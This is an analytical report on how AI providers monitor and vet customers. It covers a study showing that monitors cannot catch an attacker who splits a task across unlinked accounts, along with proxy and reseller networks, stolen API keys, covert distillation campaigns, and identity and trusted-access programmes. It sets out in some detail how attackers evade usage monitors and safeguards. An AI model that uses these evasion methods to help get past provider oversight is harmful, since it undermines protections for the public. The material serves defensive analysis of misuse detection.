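| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clusters of requests across accounts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Perfect knowledge of what each request provides, with one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |
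| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The running summary was the best policy within both limits, and it stopped fewer than 3% of the tasks. Three other policies stopped about 5% or 6% but refused too many matched honest requests. The researchers also tested the policies on a separate group of tasks that they had not used to develop the defences. Against any policy within the limits, the attacker completed at least 99% of these tasks with one attempt and all of them with two.

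Five of the eight scoring methods were good at telling sensitive requests from ordinary traffic, with AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99. But once the researchers removed an introduction that appeared only in the honest requests, the same methods did little or no better than chance at telling the attacker's requests from matched honest ones.

That result is partly built into the test. The researchers rotated which of the matched requests counted as the attacker's without changing anything the monitor could see, so no monitor could have identified the attacker reliably. The experiment therefore cannot show that real attackers look just like honest users, but it does show how little a monitor can do if they look alike, and what would then have to be given up for full protection.

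A policy with perfect information about what each request provided stopped every attack when it kept one record for all accounts, but it refused more than a fifth of the matched honest requests. When it kept a separate record for each group of accounts that could be linked, it stopped no attacks by people who used new accounts. A monitor with perfect information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack without wrongly refusing any requests. The provider lacked this information about people, and no improvement in reading their requests made up for it.

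### How far the limit applies

TwinGate's failure in this test is consistent with the original paper's results, because the two tests measured different abilities. The original test measured whether TwinGate could find parts of harmful goals in general traffic, while this one measured whether it could distinguish an attacker from honest people who wanted the same parts. TwinGate met both limits on wrongful refusals only when it blocked nothing. Settings that met only the limit for matched requests blocked between 43% and 63% of ordinary traffic.

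The comparison also put TwinGate at a disadvantage. The researchers used the public version, which its developers had trained on questions from general safety tests rather than on programming tasks, and a flaw cut off part of the text it read. The cross-account clustering policy, which Sun and colleagues adapted from the design by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, relied on a small language model whose risk scores barely varied. A major provider could surely use a better model. Even so, the clustering system's published false alarm rates, between 1.5% and 4.3% of honest conversations, look high compared with a limit of 0.5% of ordinary requests.

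Real traffic probably falls somewhere between the two tests, depending on how many honest people want each part. With one matched honest request for every request by the attacker, the attacker completed 40% of the separate group of tasks under the running-summary policy when allowed one attempt, and 84% when allowed five. With more than eleven honest requests for each of the attacker's, the attacker completed at least 99% under every policy within the limits. Monitoring may therefore work better for rare technical needs than for the everyday programming or purchasing that makes up much of the misuse in threat reports.

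A provider might accept a rate of wrongful refusals far above the 1% limit for a capability that few people need and that could contribute to a catastrophe, as Anthropic did when it blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5. Suppose only 0.1% of honest requests touch such a capability, and the provider refuses 22.3% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate is about 0.52%, slightly less than in the earlier example. That rate would look acceptable even though the provider refused more than one in five of these requests from honest specialists, so it should report their refusal rate separately.

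Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker can reach the service through identities the provider cannot link and can combine the answers elsewhere. They assume that each part is acceptable on its own, that honest people request the same parts in ways that look the same, and that the provider decides from its request records alone. The tasks and the matched honest requests are synthetic, because public data do not show who combines answers. The paper therefore supports a claim about what monitoring can achieve under these conditions, but it does not estimate how often real attackers meet them.

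Many attackers who split a task across accounts probably don't fully hide the links between them. The testers of the clustering system reused material across accounts, and the Bangladeshi actor with 29 accounts and the account farm behind the orthopoxvirus application both left enough traces for Anthropic to connect their accounts. But published cases are a poor guide to how common this is, because a provider can only report the groups of accounts it managed to connect.

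### Adding evidence about people

Sun and colleagues describe several ways around the limit, which either give the provider information that requests lack or restrict what customers can do with the answers. The most direct is to reliably link requests to a person, which payment details, account reputation and identity verification can help with. They also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which can let customers prove something about themselves without revealing the rest.

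A link between accounts may itself also be evidence of malicious intent, because few honest customers run five accounts and hide the connection. But a provider has to establish why the accounts are connected. Colleagues may share a network address and a payment card, and networks of thousands of accounts can mix the requests of many unrelated people.

Providers can also make it harder to create new identities and try repeatedly. If a refused customer has to wait or pay for a new account before trying again, an attacker gets fewer chances to learn what passes. In the favourable case above, limiting the attacker to two attempts instead of sixteen would reduce the success rate from 92% to 37%. These measures also put off some honest customers, especially those without a conventional bank account or identity document, and a well-funded group may pay anyway.

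A provider can also control how customers use what the model produces. For a sensitive task, it could authorise only a specific project, limit the model's tools, or keep the work in a sandbox, a closed environment that the provider can observe. It would then be harder for an attacker to take parts away and combine them elsewhere, and the provider might see what the finished program does. These controls suit an agent that runs code on the provider's servers better than a chatbot that explains a method, because a user can copy the explanation out of the chat.

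## Resellers, proxy networks and stolen keys

Information about an account helps a provider judge a request only if the account holder made the request. A reseller's account carries other people's requests, a single organisation may use thousands of accounts with invented owners, and requests made with a stolen key appear under the name of the key's owner. In each case, the provider may blame the account holder for a stranger's request or trust the stranger because the account holder looks honest.

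### Many customers behind one account

Some resellers, such as the large cloud platforms, sell access to a model with the provider's permission. Unauthorised resellers often serve people whom the provider would turn away. Anthropic says that criminals increasingly supply these resellers with stolen keys, which they use until the keys' allowance runs out.

The name, payment details and network address on a reseller's account all describe the reseller. The account's history is also misleading, because it combines many customers' requests. Suppose 100 customers share an account and each sends 100 requests. As in the earlier example, suspicious requests make up 1% of an honest customer's traffic and 3% of a malicious customer's. If one customer is malicious, the account will have about 102 suspicious requests among 10,000, compared with 100 if all of them are honest. No monitor could detect that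 difference. A monitor that counts flags would instead raise false alarms, because a classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag the account about ten times even if every customer were honest.

A provider can still use the text of the requests to divide the account into projects and judge each one. The requests in one conversation usually come from one customer, and a later conversation about the same document or program probably comes from that customer too. The provider will lose track of a customer who starts on a new subject, however. A mixture of unrelated projects also suggests that the account belongs to a reseller, but a translation agency's account might look much the same.

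Resellers can have purposes that their customers don't know about. According to Anthropic, proxy services often save their customers' exchanges with the model without telling them, and some sell the transcripts to AI developers as training material. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used transcripts bought from data vendors, and that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. That service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax created it to collect answers for training. If a customer of such a service asks for help with a cover letter, the text shows that the customer wants a job but gives no sign that the service wants the answer.

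A group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50021 offered cheap access to Claude but passed its customers' requests to a different model, so the requests never reached Anthropic. The group's members, who spoke Russian and Ukrainian, also stole the customers' Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers. Strangers' requests could therefore later reach Anthropic under the customers' names.

### Many accounts behind one organisation

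An organisation can also spread its requests over many accounts, usually through a proxy service. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If the network divided the requests evenly, each account sent about 56 in ten days, or five or six a day, which is as many as an occasional chatbot user might send. A monitor would have had little reason to investigate any one account because of its volume or location.

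Comparing accounts with one another is more useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that accounts working for the Chinese developer DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half the campaign's traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try new models quickly, but unrelated customers would rarely switch in such close coordination.

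A provider may identify a network from these signs without learning whom it serves. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests from an AI developer with those of unrelated customers. Some of the accounts used by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A monitor that treated such a network as one customer would combine evidence from several organisations and many individuals. If the provider can observe nothing that the accounts share, it faces the limit on unlinked accounts described earlier.

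### Requests under a lawful owner's name

A stolen key also misleads a monitor, because the account belongs to a real customer. The owner may have passed an identity check, paid every bill and used the model honestly for years, but none of this applies to the thief. The thief can sell the key or use the model for free, and the owner appears responsible for whatever the thief does. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

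GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist mentioned earlier, worked alone and spent a month using stolen keys to attack European parties and media, as well as think tanks and software suppliers. The hacktivist tracked 42 organisations as targets and broke into at least 14 of them. About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, were taken from a platform for managing political campaigns. Claude helped build a service where visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

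The account data pointed to the keys' owners, but the requests still contained evidence of what the work was for. Few companies have an honest reason to break into a party's systems and index its supporters, so a provider could infer that the work was malicious. It would need more evidence to conclude that the owner had malicious intent. The thief would be harder to spot if the owner tested computer security for a living, since some of the owner's legitimate requests would look similar.

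A provider can look for signs of a stolen key by comparing new requests with the owner's history. If a shop has used its key only to answer customers in Dutch, a sudden run of programming work in French from a new network address deserves attention. The shop may have hired a French programmer, so before the provider bans anyone, it should ask the owner, who can usually say which requests are theirs. If the key was stolen, the provider can cancel it and keep the customer, but it also has to watch for the same work under other owners' keys, because the thief may hold more of them.

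Thieves may also want keys for the access they give. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial platforms, stole keys for several providers' models from an AI vendor. The criminal then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says that every attempt to reach the model failed and that the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own. Vetting a customer carefully is of limited use if someone else can get that customer's key.

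### Distillation in 2026

The best-measured cases of hidden purpose involve distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to companies that distil Claude covertly and without permission. Such a company needs many answers, so it leaves much more evidence than someone who needs only one.

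A single request for training material can look like one from an honest user. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic had reason to be suspicious when variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

In September 2026, Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies with what it called high confidence and gave totals for five of them. Xiaomi, an electronics company, develops the MiMo models, and Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, develops the GLM models. The daily averages below are totals divided by the number of days from May to July.

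| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

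The totals cover very different periods, so they are a poor guide to which campaign was most intense. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The totals also do not measure how many answers ended up in a training set. Zhipu, for example, used many of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges it relayed.

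Anthropic's February disclosure covered three companies, about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times its February figure. DeepSeek may have greatly expanded its campaign, but Anthropic may also have become better at recognising it.

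Anthropic's figures for Alibaba changed within months. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic's letter to two US senators, dated 10 June, gave a count of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. At least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges must therefore have taken place after 5 June or been missing from the first count. If they all took place after that date, Alibaba would have averaged about 2.2 million a day until the end of July, which is plausible because Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day.

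The numbers of accounts are harder to reconcile. The September report describes one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second of unstated size, with more than 3,500 accounts in use at the peak. Anthropic may have counted accounts differently in June, but outsiders cannot check either figure.

Other providers report the same problem. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek may have used its data to train a rival model, and Google's 2026 threat tracker was about adversarial distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since agreed to share information about such attempts. The OpenAI and Google reports make it less likely that Anthropic has mistaken a few unusual customers for a wider practice, but they do not confirm Anthropic's figures.

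### Finding the organisation first

Anthropic says it looks for irregular activity and account metadata (details such as addresses and timing) that suggest a proxy network. It then tries to identify the organisation behind the network before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time. Banning single accounts achieves little because the network replaces them. Even banning a large group may not work for long. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to its second.

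However, another week of observation at the peak of Alibaba's campaign would have allowed up to about 21 million more exchanges. A wrong attribution also does more damage when a provider uses it to close thousands of accounts at once. Waiting makes sense if it is likely to reveal a much larger part of the network, but much less sense when each answer could be dangerous, as in weapons work.

In February, Anthropic said it had based some of its attributions on network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports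 that the accounts in the Alibaba campaign shared one fixed prompt, so Anthropic could treat them as a single effort. A shared prompt is good evidence of coordination, but the provider needs other evidence to identify the organisation.

Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract training material. When it is confident that it has found one, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts. It does not publish the classifiers' error rates. Honest customers can resemble distillers, for example when a researcher tests a model with thousands of versions of one question or a company processes a large archive. The provider can ask them what they are doing, and can require an identity check if it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported region.

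A distiller needs many answers, so a monitor can detect the campaign even if it misses individual requests, but it has to catch most of the requests to prevent the harm. If Anthropic had blocked 90% of Alibaba's exchanges, about 15 million would still have gone through, nearly as many as it attributed to all three companies in February. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

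For this reason, Anthropic has also made the answers less useful for training, for instance by having Claude summarise its internal reasoning. This works without Anthropic having to judge who is asking or why. Stronger safeguards can also lead a distiller to switch to other models. Zhipu gave up trying to learn hacking skills from Claude Fable after Anthropic's cyber safeguards spoiled its results. It turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

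### What the accused companies and other critics dispute

The accused companies have said little in public. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment sent outside business hours. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper covered the June accusation. This silence is weak evidence either way, since companies often have legal reasons not to comment.

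In July, US officials claimed that Moonshot had covertly distilled American models, including Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that only 15 days had separated the public releases of Fable and K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). This is a good argument against Fable having contributed much to K3. Anthropic's September report is consistent with that, because the report's only distillation case involving Fable was Zhipu's. But the argument does not apply to Claude's older Opus models, to which Moonshot sent most of the customer requests in the ten-day case.

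Shen also quotes AI experts who called the July accusations "political" and "reckless" and complained that the officials had not justified them. Anthropic later published its September figures, but it has not released the metadata behind its attributions, so this objection is only partly answered. The experts also pointed out that nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers. This concerns whether distillation is theft, and they could be right about that even if every figure is correct.

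In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA issued a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. In it, the agencies also accused companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, according to an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Such subscriptions may be harder to detect than accounts opened with stolen cards, because someone has paid for them.

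The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, describes distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The traffic figures can't establish this, because a count of exchanges can show that a company had access to a model, but not how much the company's own model improved as a result. Measuring that would require knowing what went into the training and how the model would have performed without the distilled data.

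China's Commerce Ministry replied that the advisory had no basis in evidence or law. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique, that American developers have used it on Chinese models too, and that Washington applies a double standard. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, made a similar argument in June. He told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that the accusations were meant to hold back China's technology. Tian is not a fully independent source, given his connection with SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

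Anthropic has interests of its own. It competes with the companies it accuses, supports limits on chip exports to China, and was preparing to go public when it published the September report. Music publishers are suing it for copying song lyrics to train Claude, which Anthropic says is fair use. Critics can fairly ask why it objects when others train on Claude's answers, though a double standard would not make the traffic data false.

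Lichtenberg (2026) places the February accusations in a long debate over where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins. A provider can close an account without settling that debate, because false identities and stolen payment cards break its rules anyway. There is good published evidence that large coordinated networks exist. Linking them to particular companies depends on metadata that only Anthropic and its partners have seen, and the effect on those companies' models is the least certain.

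### Users who never chose Claude

The customers whose requests Moonshot relayed had asked Kimi for help. They had not opened false accounts or tried to get around Anthropic's regional block. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told them where their requests were going. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of relaying requests from selected customers who used DeepSeek's models through coding tools.

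In these cases, a proxy service supplied the account, a customer wrote the request, and Moonshot or DeepSeek decided to send it to Claude. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic considers likely to have links with the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. An IT worker whose request came through DeepSeek was handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence. A monitor that attributed such requests to the account holder would identify the wrong person. It would also be wrong to conclude that the Kimi user was trying to evade the block, although the surveillance may have been as troubling as it looked.

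Anthropic believes that Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations with MiMo and later replayed them through Claude, without using Claude's answers to serve those customers. Xiaomi therefore set the time, speed and order of the requests. Many of the customers had reached MiMo through routing services that are popular in the United States and Europe, so one person's words could pass through a routing service, Xiaomi and a proxy network before reaching Anthropic.

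The replayed conversations were in at least a dozen languages and contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people. These people were not Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic could identify them only from personal details they had never meant to send it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told NDTV Profit that it would be "a large privacy scandal" if Anthropic or one of its competitors did the same.

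Chinese regulators seem to have taken the privacy claims seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing unnamed sources, that China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reports that officials went to the companies' offices to interview executives and staff. The investigation lends the relay claims some support from a government that had rejected the wider accusations, though an investigation is not a finding.

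Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* says that the regulator first summoned all seven companies and that Moonshot routed more than 23 million exchanges to Claude. The second claim could suggest that customers wrote all of those exchanges, but Anthropic gives that number for Moonshot's whole campaign. Its only count of relayed customer requests is almost 300,000 over ten days. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, points out that the investigation does not focus on Alibaba's larger campaign. Anthropic has not accused Alibaba of passing on its customers' conversations.

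## Identity checks and trusted access

A provider can also ask customers to prove who they are before it serves them. AI companies have taken this method from banks, which call it "know your customer", or KYC. When a person opens an account, a US bank must collect their name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify their identity. For most companies, it must also identify anyone who owns a quarter or more of the business. KYC aims to prevent money laundering, as IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) noted when OpenAI started verifying its business customers.

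Banks keep checking customers after they open an account. They learn each customer's normal activity so they can spot unusual activity, and they examine risky customers more closely. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a blog post on Anthropic's restrictions, identifies the same steps in the company's vetting of security professionals. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank checks a transfer against that customer's own history, while Anthropic's classifiers mostly block certain types of task regardless of who asks. A bank can also watch the money move, but an AI provider rarely sees what a customer does with an answer.

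### What each check adds

The simplest check confirms that someone can be reached at an email address or phone number. This slows automated sign-ups but provides almost no evidence of what the person intends to do.

A provider can learn a little more about a customer from their payment method. Anthropic sometimes asks customers to verify theirs, although Anthropic's *Why am I being asked to verify my payment method?* says they can postpone this for 24 hours at a time. Providers can link accounts that share a card, as in DeepSeek's case, but a stolen card identifies the wrong person.

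A government ID, especially with a live photograph of the holder, links an account to an identifiable person. The provider can then recognise a banned customer who tries to return with the same document, and the police know whom to look for. The ID does not show what the customer intends to do with the model.

When the customer is an organisation, the provider can check that it exists and that the applicant is authorised to act for it. This is the first check that gives much evidence of intent, because the provider can compare requests with the organisation's known business. For example, a request for help breaking into computers would be suspicious if it came from a bakery. The comparison fails when the harmful work resembles the legitimate business, as it did with the advertising agency behind some 70 fake news sites, whose business was writing persuasive text.

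Ownership shows who may control an organisation and benefit from its work. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional ban to companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. This closes a gap in the location-based ban, but it excludes harmless subsidiaries along with harmful ones because it uses ownership as a proxy for purpose.

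Finally, the provider can ask customers what they want the model for. Malicious customers can lie, as the hacker with the capture-the-flag story did, but the provider can still compare their later requests with what they said. A stated use also makes a ban easier to justify, since the provider only needs to show that the customer departed from it.

Identity checks therefore mostly help a provider link accounts, hold someone responsible and make it expensive to start again after a ban. The last effect depends on how quickly the provider catches misuse:

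cost per answer = c ÷ k

If a new verified account costs the attacker c and gives k useful answers before it is banned, each useful answer costs c/k. For illustration, suppose an account costs $200. Each useful answer costs $4 if the provider bans the account after 50 of them, and $40 if it bans the account after five. A network of 5,000 such accounts would cost $1 million, which would stop a lone hacktivist but probably not a large AI company.

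### Checks on ordinary customers

OpenAI introduced its "Verified Organization" process in April 2025. It unlocked advanced models for customers who showed a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation at a time, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). According to Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, OpenAI probably wanted to keep out malicious developers and tie each developer to a single organisation. The limit on IDs directly serves the second aim.

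The process had grown by October 2026, when OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* described an identity check for people and a separate business check. A product may require either or both. For the business check, OpenAI can ask for the organisation's legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents and intended use. It may compare these with official records and screen the organisation for risk. A customer who fails keeps the access they already had.

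Avivah Litan, an analyst quoted by IT Brew, pointed out that the original process verified organisations but not individual users. She considered it simpler than Microsoft's approach but less suited to large companies, because Microsoft's checks work with the systems companies already use to identify their staff. Google offers administrator controls for its Gemini app. A company can use controls like these to decide which employees may use a model, but the provider can't use them to determine whether the company itself is honest.

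Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that customers may have to verify their identity when using certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. As described earlier, signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can also prompt a check. Customers show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, runs the check, which usually takes less than five minutes. OpenAI also asks some ordinary users for ID and, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, makes no exceptions.

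Checking identities only for suspicious accounts spares most customers the inconvenience, but the provider must first notice something suspicious. The Moscow procurement manager's requests for quotes might never have triggered a check. Even a check might have revealed only the Russian address, not the military customers.

### Vetted access for security work

Providers ask for much more evidence when a customer wants help that their safeguards normally block. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people who defend computer systems. By April, it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). In August it divided the programme, now part of its Daybreak security products, into two levels, Blue and Red.

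Anthropic began more narrowly, giving its most capable model in April 2026 to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. It did this through Project Glasswing, as its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes. It also ran a Cyber Verification Program with a single level of access for less powerful models. In October, it split that programme into three tiers and added its Mythos models. The table describes both companies' programmes as of around the end of November.

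| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking and fixing weaknesses | Individuals need an ID check and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Advanced security tests and research, with specialised models | The newest specialised model needs separate approval |
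| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue | No default limit on the number of users |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and building tools for such tests | Up to 75 people from a named team |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Up to 25 people; reviewed in collaboration with the US government |

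The higher tiers unlock far more. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests of the kind a skilled attacker might make. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access. Blue removes the separate safeguards around the model but leaves the model's own refusals in place. An individual who passes the ID check therefore gets help with routine defence and almost none with the most dangerous requests. By the end of November, OpenAI was also applying its standard safeguards to Blue customers on its newest models, unless they had Red approval too.

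Vetting can go beyond identity, as it does for Anthropic's Red Team Access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an established testing firm can rely on recognised accreditation. A smaller one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or a redacted contract or report. Anthropic wants sources it can check independently, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These records are much stronger evidence than a user's claim in a prompt to be authorised, because an honest firm already has most of them and an impostor would need a year or more to build them.

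In April, OpenAI presented know-your-customer (KYC) checks as a clear and objective way to decide who gets access, so that it would not have to choose arbitrarily between defenders. These decisions still involve some judgement. OpenAI now says it also considers the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

The two companies also seem to judge some customers differently. OpenAI counts defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass capabilities on or repurpose them. It also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Both concerns apply even when the applicant is sincere, as most of Biopreparat's scientists were.

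### Monitoring after approval

Approved users are still monitored. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data unless they have an exemption, and by default its staff must be able to review what the automated systems flag. OpenAI treats zero data retention separately from approval. A customer who uses its newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, without retention must set up Private Safety Processing, the system that sends OpenAI a safety signal but not the text.

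Both companies also try to ensure that only the approved customer uses the account. From October 2026, individual Daybreak members need a physical security key to sign in. OpenAI accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from approved network addresses. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their API keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting API keys in the programme on 15 December 2026. These measures limit what a thief can do, but they don't stop a dishonest customer. Under the seven-day rule, the key stolen by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates would have stopped working within days.

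OpenAI's contract also gives organisations a financial reason to be careful. Those that join must certify that their application answers are true and report any changes, and false information counts as a serious breach. They are responsible for everything done with their credentials, and must cover third-party claims if someone uses those credentials to break the programme's terms. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. A large company will probably watch its staff more closely because it has assets to lose, but a shell company could ignore the threat. OpenAI says it does not expect the measures to prevent all misuse.

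### Vetted access for biology

OpenAI runs a similar scheme for biology, *Trusted access for biology research*. It asks organisations to describe themselves and their proposed work so that it can distinguish "credible, well-governed" users from people with no legitimate scientific need. The scheme offers access to OpenAI's general models. GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life sciences, became available to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

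This vetting should keep out someone who has no laboratory and no scientific reason to ask. It will do much less to identify a state weapons programme inside a respectable institute, unless the reviewer also makes the wider enquiries that Gregory Koblentz described.

Anthropic's approval for cyber work does not relax its biology safeguards, so a customer has to earn trust separately in each field. This is sensible, because a good record in testing bank software is poor evidence that someone should get help with biological viruses. Anthropic was still preparing its biology programme.

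### Proposals and laws

Governments first considered customer checks for companies that rent out computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government make these companies identify customers who buy enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The companies would also keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argued that this would close a gap in export controls, since a foreign developer that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them. A company can also cut off a customer's rented computing power at any time, which is easier than getting a chip back after it has been sold.

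The scheme would use a threshold that officials could change, so that most customers would face no extra checks. It therefore suits the training of a large model, which takes a great deal of computing power, much better than the misuse of a finished one, which can take almost none, as with the Moscow manager's emails.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along similar lines. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers, and the cloud companies to report foreign customers training large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The rule drew on orders that President Trump signed in January 2021 and President Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The proposal was about rented computers on which customers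 run their own software, so it would probably not have covered people who only asked a chatbot questions.

California's bill SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a powerful model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but does not include this identification requirement.

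The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 lists limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a safety measure. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers who sign decide which measures suit a model. European data protection law also discourages blanket identity checks, because a company may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose. A provider can therefore justify an ID check more easily for an advanced hacking model than for a homework chatbot.

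Some rules place the check closer to the potential harm. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. A DNA supplier can see what the customer wants to make, so it has better evidence than an AI provider that sees only a discussion of an experiment.

### When a verified customer is still a risk

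A person can pass an ID check and then let someone else use the account, so the identity the provider verified is no longer the user's. A physical security key makes casual sharing harder, but it shows only that the user has the key. The provider therefore has to notice when the way the account is used no longer fits the person it verified.

Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company for its proxy service. An official register could have confirmed that the company existed without revealing whom it served. Asking about ownership helps if the register is accurate, and Anthropic's one-year rule for smaller testing firms at least prevents someone from creating a firm just before applying.

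True credentials can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an attacker with suspected links to ShinyHunters who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies. The attacker had also broken into both companies and extorted them. Anthropic invites people who earn such rewards to apply for Defense Access, and the two payments would have looked to a reviewer like evidence of honest work.

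Vetting an organisation also leaves open what each employee will do. If every approved user independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing access, the chance that at least one person in a group of n will do so is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

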